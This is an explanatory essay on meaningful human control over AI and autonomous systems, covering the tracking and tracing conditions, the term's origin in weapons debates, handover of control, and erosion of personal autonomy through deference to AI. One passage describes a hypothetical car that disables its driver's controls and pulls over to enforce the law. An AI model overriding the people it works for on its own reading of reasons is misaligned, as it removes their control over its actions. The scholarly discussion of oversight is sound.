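# Meaningful human control over AI: what handing over control requires, and how dependence on AI can erode self-determination

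## What do control, transfer of control and heteronomy mean?

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an automated system that makes a human rightly answerable for what the system does. The idea comes from arms control, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers now apply it to cars, hospitals and office software. Personal autonomy, a much older subject, means governing one's beliefs and actions by reasons and values that are one's own. Both matter whenever people let AI systems act or decide for them, and the two are easy to confuse.

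A loan officer at a bank reads applications and decides who gets credit. The bank buys an AI system that ranks the applications by estimated risk of default. At first the officer considers the ranking alongside the rest of the file, and she sometimes lends to an applicant the system ranked poorly. But the rankings mostly look sensible and the queue is long, so after some months she reads only the files near the cut-off. Then the bank lets the system accept and refuse applicants by itself. The officer confirms the results in batches with a click, and she decides only the few unusual cases that come back to her.

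This case raises two questions. The first is who controls the system. If it refuses a sound applicant, could anybody have made it do otherwise, and who answers for the refusal? The second is whose judgement the officer is using. She used to have views about what makes a borrower trustworthy. She may still have them and find that the rankings match them, or she may have stopped forming views and believe whatever the ranking implies. An inspector could answer most of the first question from the bank's software and procedures, but the second would take a long conversation with the officer, and even she might not be sure.

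### Operational and meaningful control

Operational control is directly steering a system from moment to moment, as a driver steers a car. The loan officer had something like it when she decided every file, and she gave it up when the system took over, which was the reason for buying it. Losing operational control doesn't necessarily mean losing meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a person can control an outcome, in the sense that matters for responsibility, without steering the system or being nearby when the outcome occurs. They require that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them (tracking), and that its behaviour can be traced to a human who understands both the system and their own answerability for it (tracing). That human could be a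 designer or whoever wrote the bank's credit policy, so someone may have meaningful control even if the loan officer has none.

Nothing happens without the officer's click, but she isn't steering, because the system has already sorted the applicants by then. Her click may not be meaningful control either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be present and able to influence one part of a process while having no influence over the parts that matter more morally. The officer can reverse a refusal, for example, but she can't change which facts about an applicant the system counts. She may also have too little information or too few options, like somebody who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even a person whose action makes a real causal difference can lack meaningful control if she misjudges what the system can do. If the officer wrongly believes that the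 risk score reflects an applicant's recent redundancy, it would be odd to say that she controls the effects of her clicks.

The same problem arises in hiring. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe a system that scores recorded job interviews from facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores. A manager who signs off the recommendations without assessing anybody may hold final authority over who gets the job, but has little ability to use it. An officer can still exercise real control by approving recommendations, provided they have time to read, know the system's weak spots and sometimes refuse.

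Even if the bank names somebody as responsible, a lack of meaningful control can leave a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which somebody ought to answer but nobody can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example that largely applies to the bank too. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that its users will make the morally important decisions. The users know that the decisions are theirs but overrate the system. As a result, nobody both understands the system's limits and feels answerable for the decisions, even if no one person was grossly careless.

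An institution can't fairly close such a gap by decree. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, observe that the law usually determines whether a person was in control by some independent standard and only then attaches consequences. Declaring the officer in control because the bank needs somebody to blame reverses that order. Abbink and colleagues cite the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle failed to brake in time and the operator did not intervene. The court found only the operator liable, but the US transport safety board named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause, so others may also have been responsible.

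Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control, and so would a bank that deliberately built a system to turn away a disfavoured group. In both cases it is clear whom to blame, and making that clear is a large part of the concept's purpose. More human control is not always better, either. Abbink and colleagues note that machines can be safer than people in some tasks, and that a self-driving car cannot drive drunk.

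### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in an argument about British drones. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was looser. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as only a small technical step, and said this could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the control of weapons, compared the two statements. It objected that a promise of "human control" excludes very little, since some human always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission. It called instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The people planning an attack would need adequate information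 about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects. A human would have to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the outcome.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" and records that many states welcomed it at a UN meeting of experts in May 2014. The paper also notes that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were to control the weapon, certain functions of it or each attack. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre had noticed that a great many existing weapons, which hardly anyone objected to, would fail one of the minimum standards proposed at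 that meeting.

Two years later Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not supply that control. The second premise also describes the loan officer's click. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" mainly marked a concept that still needed a definition. This vagueness probably helped the concept spread. Abbink and colleagues suggest that states liked a formula that left room for some automation and spared them from defining "autonomy". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics still call the concept ill-defined and say it gives designers too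 little concrete guidance.

The idea then moved from weapons to civilian machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued for this in 2018 on the grounds that traffic accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Their first example was self-driving cars. In 2021, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues listed discussions of truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Most recently, researchers have applied the idea to software agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that sorts, answers and declines dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour.

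An attack is a discrete event, and one can at least imagine a person considering each one. But in a stream of small emails or loans, each item may matter little even though their combined effect matters. UNIDIR's question of what the control is supposed to be *over* therefore also applies to civilian uses of AI. In lending, it could be control over the refusal of a particular applicant or over the bank's pattern of lending.

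### Handover and handback

A transfer of control occurs when the power to decide or act passes between a human and a machine. Writers on driving use "handover" and "handoff" loosely, often for the moment when the car returns control to the driver. Using one word for each direction is clearer. A handover passes control from a human to a machine, as when the bank lets the system decide. A handback passes it from a machine to a human. Either can initiate a handback, as when the system sends an odd file to the officer or the officer takes back a file she has doubts about.

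Control does not have to pass all at once. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two arrangements for partly automated driving. In one, the driver and the automation both act on the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, full authority transfers to the driver when the driver applies force to the wheel.

People also transfer control without meaning to. A driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) described tapping the brake by reflex on the way into a corner, which switched the automation off and handed control back to the driver. The loan officer accidentally transferred control in the other direction. She stopped reading most of the files months before the bank officially let the system decide, so much of the power to decide had already passed to the system, and nobody recorded it. Probably the worst confusion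 is one that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention, in which the driver believes that the car has control while the car's software treats the driver as having it.

A handover transfers power, but it doesn't transfer responsibility in the same way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans can bear. If they are right, any responsibility the officer gives up in a handover can pass only to another person, such as her manager or the system's designer. If it passes to nobody, the result is a responsibility gap.

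### Two meanings of "autonomous"

When engineers call a machine autonomous, they usually mean that it has functional autonomy, the ability to operate without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has a fair amount of functional autonomy. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), an experiment on moral attitudes towards AI, defines autonomy similarly, as the capacity to behave independently without needing human control or supervision.

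Personal autonomy is a different property. Theories of it disagree a good deal, but according to *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), they all treat the capacity for self-determination as fundamental. John Stuart Mill's version, quoted in *Meaningful human command* (2023), requires a person to observe, reason, gather the materials for a decision, make it, and then have the firmness to stick to it. The loan system can run unattended, but it does not consider what credit is for, just as the vacuum cleaner does not consider whether clean floors are worth having.

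Although we use the word "autonomy" for both machines and people, more autonomy for a machine doesn't by definition mean less for a person. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) comes close to suggesting that it does when it describes an area of conflict between the autonomy of an AI application and the autonomy of its users. The two can conflict, since an application that selects what its users see may well narrow their choices. In other cases, a person may gain autonomy too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues count greater independence for older people among the moral reasons that bear on automated vehicles, and a person who can no longer drive does seem to govern more of their own life with a car that needs no driver.

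Heteronomy is the opposite of personal autonomy. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself its own law, and heteronomous when its law comes from elsewhere, whether from another's command or from its own inclinations. Present-day usage is looser, and heteronomy here means being governed by something other than one's own judgement. Cognitive heteronomy, a form particularly relevant to the loan officer, means willingly deferring to another's judgement instead of forming one's own. In *Kant and the Designation of AI as Autonomous or Heteronomous*, Franz doubts that AI is either autonomous or heteronomous in Kant's full sense. Because AI sets no ends, he suggests calling it heteronomous only derivatively, as a tool of beings who set them.

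### Why the two questions come apart

Suppose the bank gives the loan officer real power over the system. She learns where it goes wrong, adjusts its thresholds, reverses bad refusals and answers to applicants for the results. Suppose she also asks it how much risk a bank ought to take, and whether a first-time buyer deserves more patience than a landlord with six flats, and adopts its answers without weighing them. She still controls the system well, because it does what she wants. But what she wants came from the system, so her personal autonomy is impaired, at least at work.

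The reverse is more familiar, where someone forms her own judgement but has no control over the decision. Another officer reads a refused file, concludes that the applicant is sound and can explain why, but the refusal has gone out and she has no authority to recall it. Most applicants are in the same position.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper argues that much of the existing discussion concerns people's inability to constrain AI systems and says too little about whether people can still get what they care about, which they might manage without controlling the systems directly. The definition usefully includes deciding what one wants, but it uses one word for both setting goals and achieving them. The officer with the borrowed goals is an awkward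 case for it, because she has stopped setting her own goals without obviously losing the *ability* to do so. Describing what has gone wrong with her requires a word for whether her goals are her own, and "control" doesn't express that very well.

The two losses also tend to affect different people. When nobody controls the lending system, the applicants suffer first. When the officer stops judging for herself, the loss is hers, even if every loan turns out well. Fixing one problem can leave the other in place. A button that halts the system doesn't help an officer who no longer has a view about when to press it, and a colleague without the button still can't halt the system, however well trained her judgement is.

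Still, control and autonomy may not be entirely separate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that no human properly understands and endorses to a brainwashed person, who acts on someone else's reasons. If the system had manipulated the officer into adopting her standards, it would be doubtful whether her control over it was really her own, and the damage to her autonomy would undermine her control as well. Ordinary deference is much milder. She can stop deferring whenever she likes, and most people would probably still hold her answerable for the loans she makes on borrowed standards.

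## When is a human in meaningful control of a system that acts on its own?

The comparison between an uncontrolled system and a brainwashed person comes from a philosophical debate about free will that is far older than AI. The debate is about when people control their actions well enough to deserve praise or blame for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended one theory from that debate, which concerned a single human mind, to people who act through machines. Much of the later work on meaningful control, including the criticism of it, starts from their two conditions, tracking and tracing.

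Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes as long as they have a capacity for rational control. Some philosophers hold instead that responsibility requires a special power to decide free of prior causes. Machines lack that power, so on this view responsibility seems to vanish whenever somebody delegates a decision to one. Others hold that nobody has the power and so nobody is ever responsible, in which case no design could make anyone responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt compatibilism without defending it, so a reader who rejects it will have doubts about what follows.

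### Guidance control

In a theory published in 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has "guidance control" over an action if the mechanism that led to it, such as deliberation, habit or a craving, is moderately reason-responsive and is the person's own.

A mechanism is reason-responsive if it would lead the person to act differently given good reason to. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, an agoraphobic sees somebody in the street who needs help. She agrees that she ought to help and could do so without serious risk, but her phobia stops her from going outside. The standard is only moderate responsiveness, because people often ignore good reasons and still deserve blame for it. The mechanism has to lead the person to recognise strong reasons and act on them across a broad enough range of circumstances, but not in all of them.

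Asking what would have happened in other circumstances is only a way to describe the mechanism that actually operated. A decision can be reason-responsive even if no contrary reason ever turns up, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Suppose the loan officer approves a sound application. The test of her guidance control is whether she would have refused it if the applicant had forged the payslips. She probably would have when she read every file, but now that she clicks through batches she would approve the forged application too, so she lacks guidance control even over the approvals that happen to be right.

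The second condition, ownership, deals with people whose mechanism responds well to reasons, but to reasons that somebody else planted, for example through brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. To own a mechanism, a person must have taken responsibility for it, which means she sees, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or resent her for those effects. A person can take responsibility even for a poor mechanism. For example, somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random and has to accept the blame for the result.

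### Tracking

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that many philosophers and cognitive scientists now describe the mind as extending into tools and surroundings, and they propose to count an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. One can accept this without believing that the bank's software is literally part of anyone's mind, because it is enough that the bank uses the software to refuse people.

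Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what reason-responsiveness means for a mechanism made of people, sensors and code. In their example, a television viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the match against Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off and concludes that Federer is champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final, which Federer won. The match later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that Federer won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

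Nozick concluded that a person knows a proposition P only if P is true, the person believes it, and two conditionals hold:

1. If P were false, the person would not believe P.
2. If P were true, the person would believe P.

The second conditional isn't trivial, because it covers situations slightly different from the actual one. A belief that meets both conditionals *tracks* the truth, as a thermometer's mercury tracks the temperature of a room. The same test works for an instrument. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor system to learn whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact provided it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. A probabilistic system can pass, though somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

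Control requires more than tracking facts, since a weapon could detect children reliably and fire regardless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that the system's behaviour also vary with the moral reasons of the relevant humans. Their first necessary condition for meaningful human control is that a decision-making system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and equipment separate the human from the effects. A system that responded to the right reasons would still fail this condition if nobody could show that it did.

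A well-known image classifier fails the condition. It was trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it sorted new pictures correctly. But most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. The conditionals are false despite its record, because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf and would presumably miss a wolf on grass.

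A lending system could do the same with postcodes. It might predict defaults well for years because poor streets have more of them, and then refuse a creditworthy applicant who lives on one. A high accuracy score on past cases can't rule this out unless enough of those cases are ones in which the stand-in doesn't match the real property.

The condition requires a system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. A system can sometimes ignore its operator and still satisfy the condition by responding to the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers. The required sensitivity also varies between systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a care robot to respond more readily to a user's distress than a shop robot would. They also accept that a system's surroundings can help it meet the condition. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under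 meaningful control if the road authority gives automated cars their own lane.

### Tracing

Ownership becomes the second condition, tracing. Theorists of responsibility already apply tracing to people who could not help what they did at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

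In these cases the path usually runs between two moments in one person's life. With an autonomous system it may run through many people and several machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that it end at a human with a proper moral understanding of the system. More exactly, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one person who:

1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
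2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

The same person must meet both requirements. In the military case, only the programmers understand the machine's limits and only the commanders feel answerable for its use. Tracing fails even though the organisation as a whole has the understanding it needs, because no individual is in a position both to foresee a failure and to recognise that it would be their fault.

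The phrase "in a position to" matters here. Commanders who could easily have learned the limits but didn't bother would arguably still meet the first requirement, and they could fairly be blamed. The commanders in this case don't meet it because they lacked adequate training or experience. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would have to assess before sending out an autonomous weapon. The general would have to consider the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and how well the operators were trained. Even if a rule requires generals to assess all this, they may not be able to.

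It is also unclear how well a person must understand the system. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough or whether expert knowledge of its inner logic is needed, and notes that the framework leaves this open so that it can fit different uses. If expert knowledge is required, there might be nobody who understands a complex machine-learning system well enough, because its developers often cannot explain a particular output.

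Tracing is also useful before anything goes wrong. Someone who understands the system and expects to answer for it has both the means and the motive to prevent harm, which is one reason to expect people to check a system before relying on it.

### Control in the service of a bad end

The commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because neither requires the system to do good. She understands the weapon and her own responsibility, which is all that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracking holds too. Although the weapon ignores many important moral reasons, it responds to her reasons and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to. The theory has to allow this. If control required good conduct, every deliberate atrocity would count as a loss of control, and the people who most deserve blame would have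 an excuse.

But the commander's case fits somewhat awkwardly with the condition's reference to *relevant moral* reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that "relevant" is a normative word, and that people who accept the condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it. They count the commander's bad reasons as relevant because she deploys the weapon. For automated cars, the relevant reasons are mainly those behind the traffic rules, and a driver's idiosyncratic reading of the rules may not count. No single principle obviously gives both answers. A bank that built its system to turn away a disfavoured group would seem to have control under the first approach but not the second.

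### Ordering reasons by their distance from the machine

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed a "proximity scale" to sort the many reasons a system might track, using cars that either a human or a computer can drive as their example. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, summarises the scale as distinguishing distal reasons, which explain why a system adopts a strategy, from proximal reasons, which explain how it carries the strategy out.

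Such a car might steer right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She intends to leave it because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants an early night before an important day at work. All of these reasons explain the same turn. The intention to steer right is proximal, meaning that it is simple and close in time to the movement. The plan to get home is more distal and contains many smaller intentions, most of which she never consciously forms. Traffic laws and social norms are more distal still, and these reasons belong to governments and whole societies rather than to the driver. Closeness in time is relative to the other reasons in the chain, so somebody on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars acts on a proximal intention even though the vehicle responds about fourteen minutes later.

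The scale helps explain a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road and drove into it. The car was responsive to its driver's proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it did not respond to his more distal aim of arriving alive, since it neither slowed down and pulled over when he failed to react to its warnings nor detected the lorry. The tracking condition therefore implies that more automation could have given the driver *more* meaningful control, because a more capable car would have served that aim better. This will seem odd to anyone who measures control by how much the human does.

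Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the scale with a rule under which a car acts on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. They imagine Lucy, who dislikes the autopilot and drives herself home through fog. The car lets her drive until it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John, travelling on autopilot, sees the same wreck but doesn't feel like helping, so he grabs the wheel to drive on. The car disables his controls, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the law obliges him to.

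Lucy would presumably be glad of what the car did, whereas John has lost control of it to the legislature. If his car is under meaningful human control, people other than John have that control. That may be the right result on a public road, but it means that a system can satisfy the tracking condition while overriding its user, so "under meaningful human control" does not guarantee that the user is in control.

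The rule also treats more distal reasons as if they were more important. A speed limit is more distal than a driver's intention to hurry a bleeding passenger to hospital, so the rule as stated would enforce the limit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the rule as one possible policy and say that others might give more room to individual freedom. A designer can use the scale to identify which reasons are relevant and whose they are, but someone still has to decide which should take priority.

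### Turning the conditions into designs

An engineer cannot do much with an instruction to "track the relevant moral reasons". So Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, derived four properties that a system of humans and AI should have.

The system needs an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car is supposed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this idea to cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can injure somebody, but that isn't an acceptable use. In hiring, the moral domain might include the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how they present themselves. Engineers can enforce some limits directly,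 as when an aircraft's software blocks commands that would make it fly unsafely. Moral limits are blurrier, so people have to judge when the system should depart from them, and they must be free to decide against using AI at all.

Humans and AI also need *compatible representations* of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. Designers of a self-driving car must decide whether it needs only a pedestrian's position and path or also their age and likely intentions. Hiring software may score "teamwork" by a standard that neither the employer nor the applicant would recognise. The employer then believes the system is responding to one reason when, as in the snow example, it is responding to another.

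Next, a person's responsibility should not exceed their *authority*, and their authority should not exceed their *ability*. A driver has full authority to brake, but little ability to do so in time if the car warns her at the last second. Similarly, the bank can fairly hold the loan officer responsible for a refusal only if she has the authority to reverse it.

Finally, there must be *explicit links* between what the AI does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A forward link means that anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means that investigators can readily trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it, which requires good records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may demand more than the original tracing condition.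 A designer might understand a system perfectly and accept responsibility for it, but that is of little use to a refused applicant if nobody can connect the refusal to the designer's choices.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at the four properties by brainstorming and sorting ideas, and they support them with argument and two imagined systems rather than trials. They consider each property necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful control, but they don't consider the four together sufficient. Each property comes in degrees, and they don't say in general how much is enough.

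Calvert's framework, which draws on published work about weapons, automated driving and healthcare, takes a wider view of the organisation around the machine and of how control changes over time. It puts the technology and its user at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Designers, manufacturers, trainers and the immediate surroundings come next, followed by regulators, governments and society. For each group, an analyst asks how it can influence the machine, whether it knows enough to do so well, and how it could improve. Calvert also calls for wide involvement of those affected, a clear division of roles between user and machine, and backup arrangements for when control fails, which the earlier theory did not include. For example, a hospital adopting diagnostic software would decide in advance whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis.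 Doctors would approve diagnoses before treatment, and the software would alert them when its confidence is low.

Calvert's most useful addition is probably the account of change over time. Calvert distinguishes deliberate changes that people make from a distance, such as a software update or a new training course, from the gradual learning of users and machines as they work. This learning can weaken control as well as improve it, though Calvert mainly discusses the improvement. The loan officer learned from long experience of the rankings to stop reading files, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that drivers with steering assistance may start to speed. A system that keeps learning after its release may also drift away from what its designers understood, which would weaken tracing even as its performance improved.

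Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to build into the framework than tracing. The framework shows which people might have relevant reasons, but designers still have to define and validate those reasons for each system. Two philosophical objections suggest this task is harder than it looks.

### If reasons are the same for everyone

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) begins with an ambiguity in the word "reason". Suppose someone takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, and the day stays dry. Her belief, together with her wish not to get wet, is her *motivating* reason, the reason she acts on. But she had no *normative* reason to take the umbrella, because no fact counted in favour of it. Defenders of the tracking condition often write about intentions and plans, which suggests that they mean motivating reasons.

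Veluwenkamp argues that "reasons" should mean normative reasons, because that is what it means in guidance control. A drug addict has motivating reasons to take the drug, since she wants it and believes it will satisfy her. But we doubt that she is in control, because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. A theory that takes its plausibility from guidance control has to use the same kind of reason.

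This reading leads to a conflict with some major moral theories. Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

A reason is agent-neutral if it applies equally to anyone in the same position, without essential reference to who they are. My reason to visit my mother is agent-relative if it is that she is *my* mother, but agent-neutral if it is that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, in which case visiting a stranger who would be just as pleased would be just as good. Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. If it is true, and an automated car ought to avoid a collision because a collision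 would cause suffering, then the operator, the designer and the passenger all have this reason. The fact that the car tracked it doesn't single out any of them, so the tracking condition can't identify who was in control. The account is therefore incompatible with classical utilitarianism and with every other theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

The objection's second premise is the most open to challenge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count, and the requirement for a particular person comes from their tracing condition. But some later defenders of the theory do rely on the premise, for instance when they make a driver's responsibility depend on how fully the vehicle responds to the driver's intentions. The objection is therefore more damaging to their accounts than to the original theory.

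Veluwenkamp gives defenders three possible responses. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, as many moral philosophers do, but this makes a standard for engineers depend on winning an old dispute in ethics. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody because they are states of a person's mind, but they can then no longer rely on guidance control. Or they can give up the second premise and use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, while tracking requires only that the system respond to good reasons and to the facts. Veluwenkamp finds this last option the most plausible.

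This defense has trouble with the unlawful attack, though. There was no good reason for the attack, so a weapon that carries it out is not responding to good reasons. If tracking is still necessary for meaningful control, the commander lacked meaningful control, although she is plainly to blame. The defender must then either say that people can be fully responsible without meaningful control, which removes much of the reason for having the concept, or stop treating tracking as a single condition. It seems better to split tracking into two questions: whether a system does what some human wants, which bears on blame, and whether it responds to good reasons, which bears on whether anybody should use it.

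Kozlovski raises a further difficulty for a system that tracks only normative reasons. It seems sensible for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. But suppose a gambling addict asks the car to drive him to a casino, where he plans to gamble with his child's college fund. Even though this is a terrible decision, it's far from obvious that the car should refuse. A machine that acted only on good reasons would sometimes have to overrule its owner, reducing the owner's personal autonomy in order to track reasons better.

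### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection would remain even if everyone agreed on whose reasons a system should track and what kind. To satisfy the tracking condition, a system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance, but sometimes there is no balance to act on. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and takes the central example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose permanently between being a lawyer and being a clarinettist. Neither career is better for her, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually wouldn't.

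A choice between two options is underdetermined when all the relevant considerations have been taken into account and they still make neither option better nor the two equally good. This doesn't arise simply because there is no unit of measurement. There is no unit of justice, yet we can tell that an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is less just than one with fair and unbiased quotas. Raz thought that underdetermination was the normal condition of human choice, and that reason usually makes several options acceptable without determining which to choose.

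Suppose the bank can make one more loan this month. One applicant is a nurse with a steady salary and almost no credit history. The other is a shopkeeper with twenty years of repaid loans and a highly variable income. A system that tracks reasons would choose whichever applicant the reasons favoured. When they favour neither, the system can still meet this condition, but the condition doesn't determine what it should do.

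Kozlovski considers three proposals from the literature and finds that none solves the problem. Limiting the system to normative reasons doesn't help, because those are often the reasons that fail to settle the choice. A moral design domain rules out some options but can still leave several. The proximity scale does better because it provides a way to rank reasons, but the ranking isn't always clear. Road safety and the independence of older people, for example, are both distal aims, and neither is clearly more distal than the other. Even when distance does produce an answer, that answer comes from the rule the designer chose, and the reasons themselves may still favour neither side.

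A defender might reply that tracking reasons only requires a system to avoid every option that those reasons rule out, so either loan would do. This seems right for a single decision, and neither applicant could complain of an injustice. It is less convincing for a system that makes ten thousand such decisions. If the system always resolves close cases in favour of applicants with steady salaries, the bank has in effect adopted a policy against shopkeepers, even though each refusal was acceptable on its own and perhaps nobody at the bank chose the policy.

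Kozlovski argues that underdetermination threatens tracing as well. People who use a system's recommendations often need access to its reasons in order to answer for the result. In a close case, even a perfect explanation will show only why the nurse was an acceptable choice, not why she got the loan and the shopkeeper didn't. If the shopkeeper asks, the officer can't explain further unless someone at some point made a choice that the reasons left open.

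Kozlovski leaves a full solution to later work but describes two philosophical views of how people choose in such cases, and each suggests a reply. On one view, the difficulty comes from vagueness. It may be unclear which of two men is balder because "balder" has more than one legitimate meaning, and we can settle the question by picking one. Similarly, the bank could decide that "creditworthy" means having a reliable income more than it means having a long record of repayment. The system would then have something definite to track, and the choice would trace to whoever wrote the definition. Because the definition is partly arbitrary, that person would have to take responsibility for it, much like someone who decides by tossing a coin.

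Ruth Chang holds the other view. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, and that a person can create a reason to choose one by committing herself to it. The woman who throws herself into the clarinet makes music the right career for her, and in doing so partly makes herself who she is. A defender of tracking could say that a system should follow the commitments of the relevant people. Those people could make some commitments in advance, much as Wood (2025) argues that limits set before a weapon's use can preserve responsibility without a human approving each attack. For example, a bank can commit itself to lending to shopkeepers and have its software act on that commitment. But if a career adviser's software picks law for the woman because its designers preferred steady incomes, it follows a commitment she never made, however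 much control the designers have over the software.

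## Must a human approve each act, or is control at a distance enough?

Whether a commitment made in advance can replace a decision made at the time is an old question in the debate about weapons. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that this definition covers machines already in use. It applies to Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets; the Harpy NG, an Israeli drone that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy; and arguably landmines.

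Military writers describe the human's position relative to a decision loop. A person "in the loop" takes a direct part in each decision, and a person "on the loop" can override the machine while it runs. Nobody can guide or stop an "off-the-loop" weapon after launch. The dispute is mainly about whether anyone can have meaningful control over such a weapon.

### A decision for each attack

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that force to be morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". The argument starts from the human right to life, which others may override only under limited conditions, and somebody has to judge whether those conditions hold. The law of war requires similar judgements, because attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and weigh expected civilian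 harm against military advantage. Asaro reads these rules as implicitly requiring a considered and informed human decision before anyone is killed. Somebody who launches a weapon without knowing whom it will target can hardly make that decision, so in practice the judgement has to come close to the attack. Asaro applies the duty to police and border guards as well as armies, and suggests that similar arguments might cover automated eviction or denial of healthcare.

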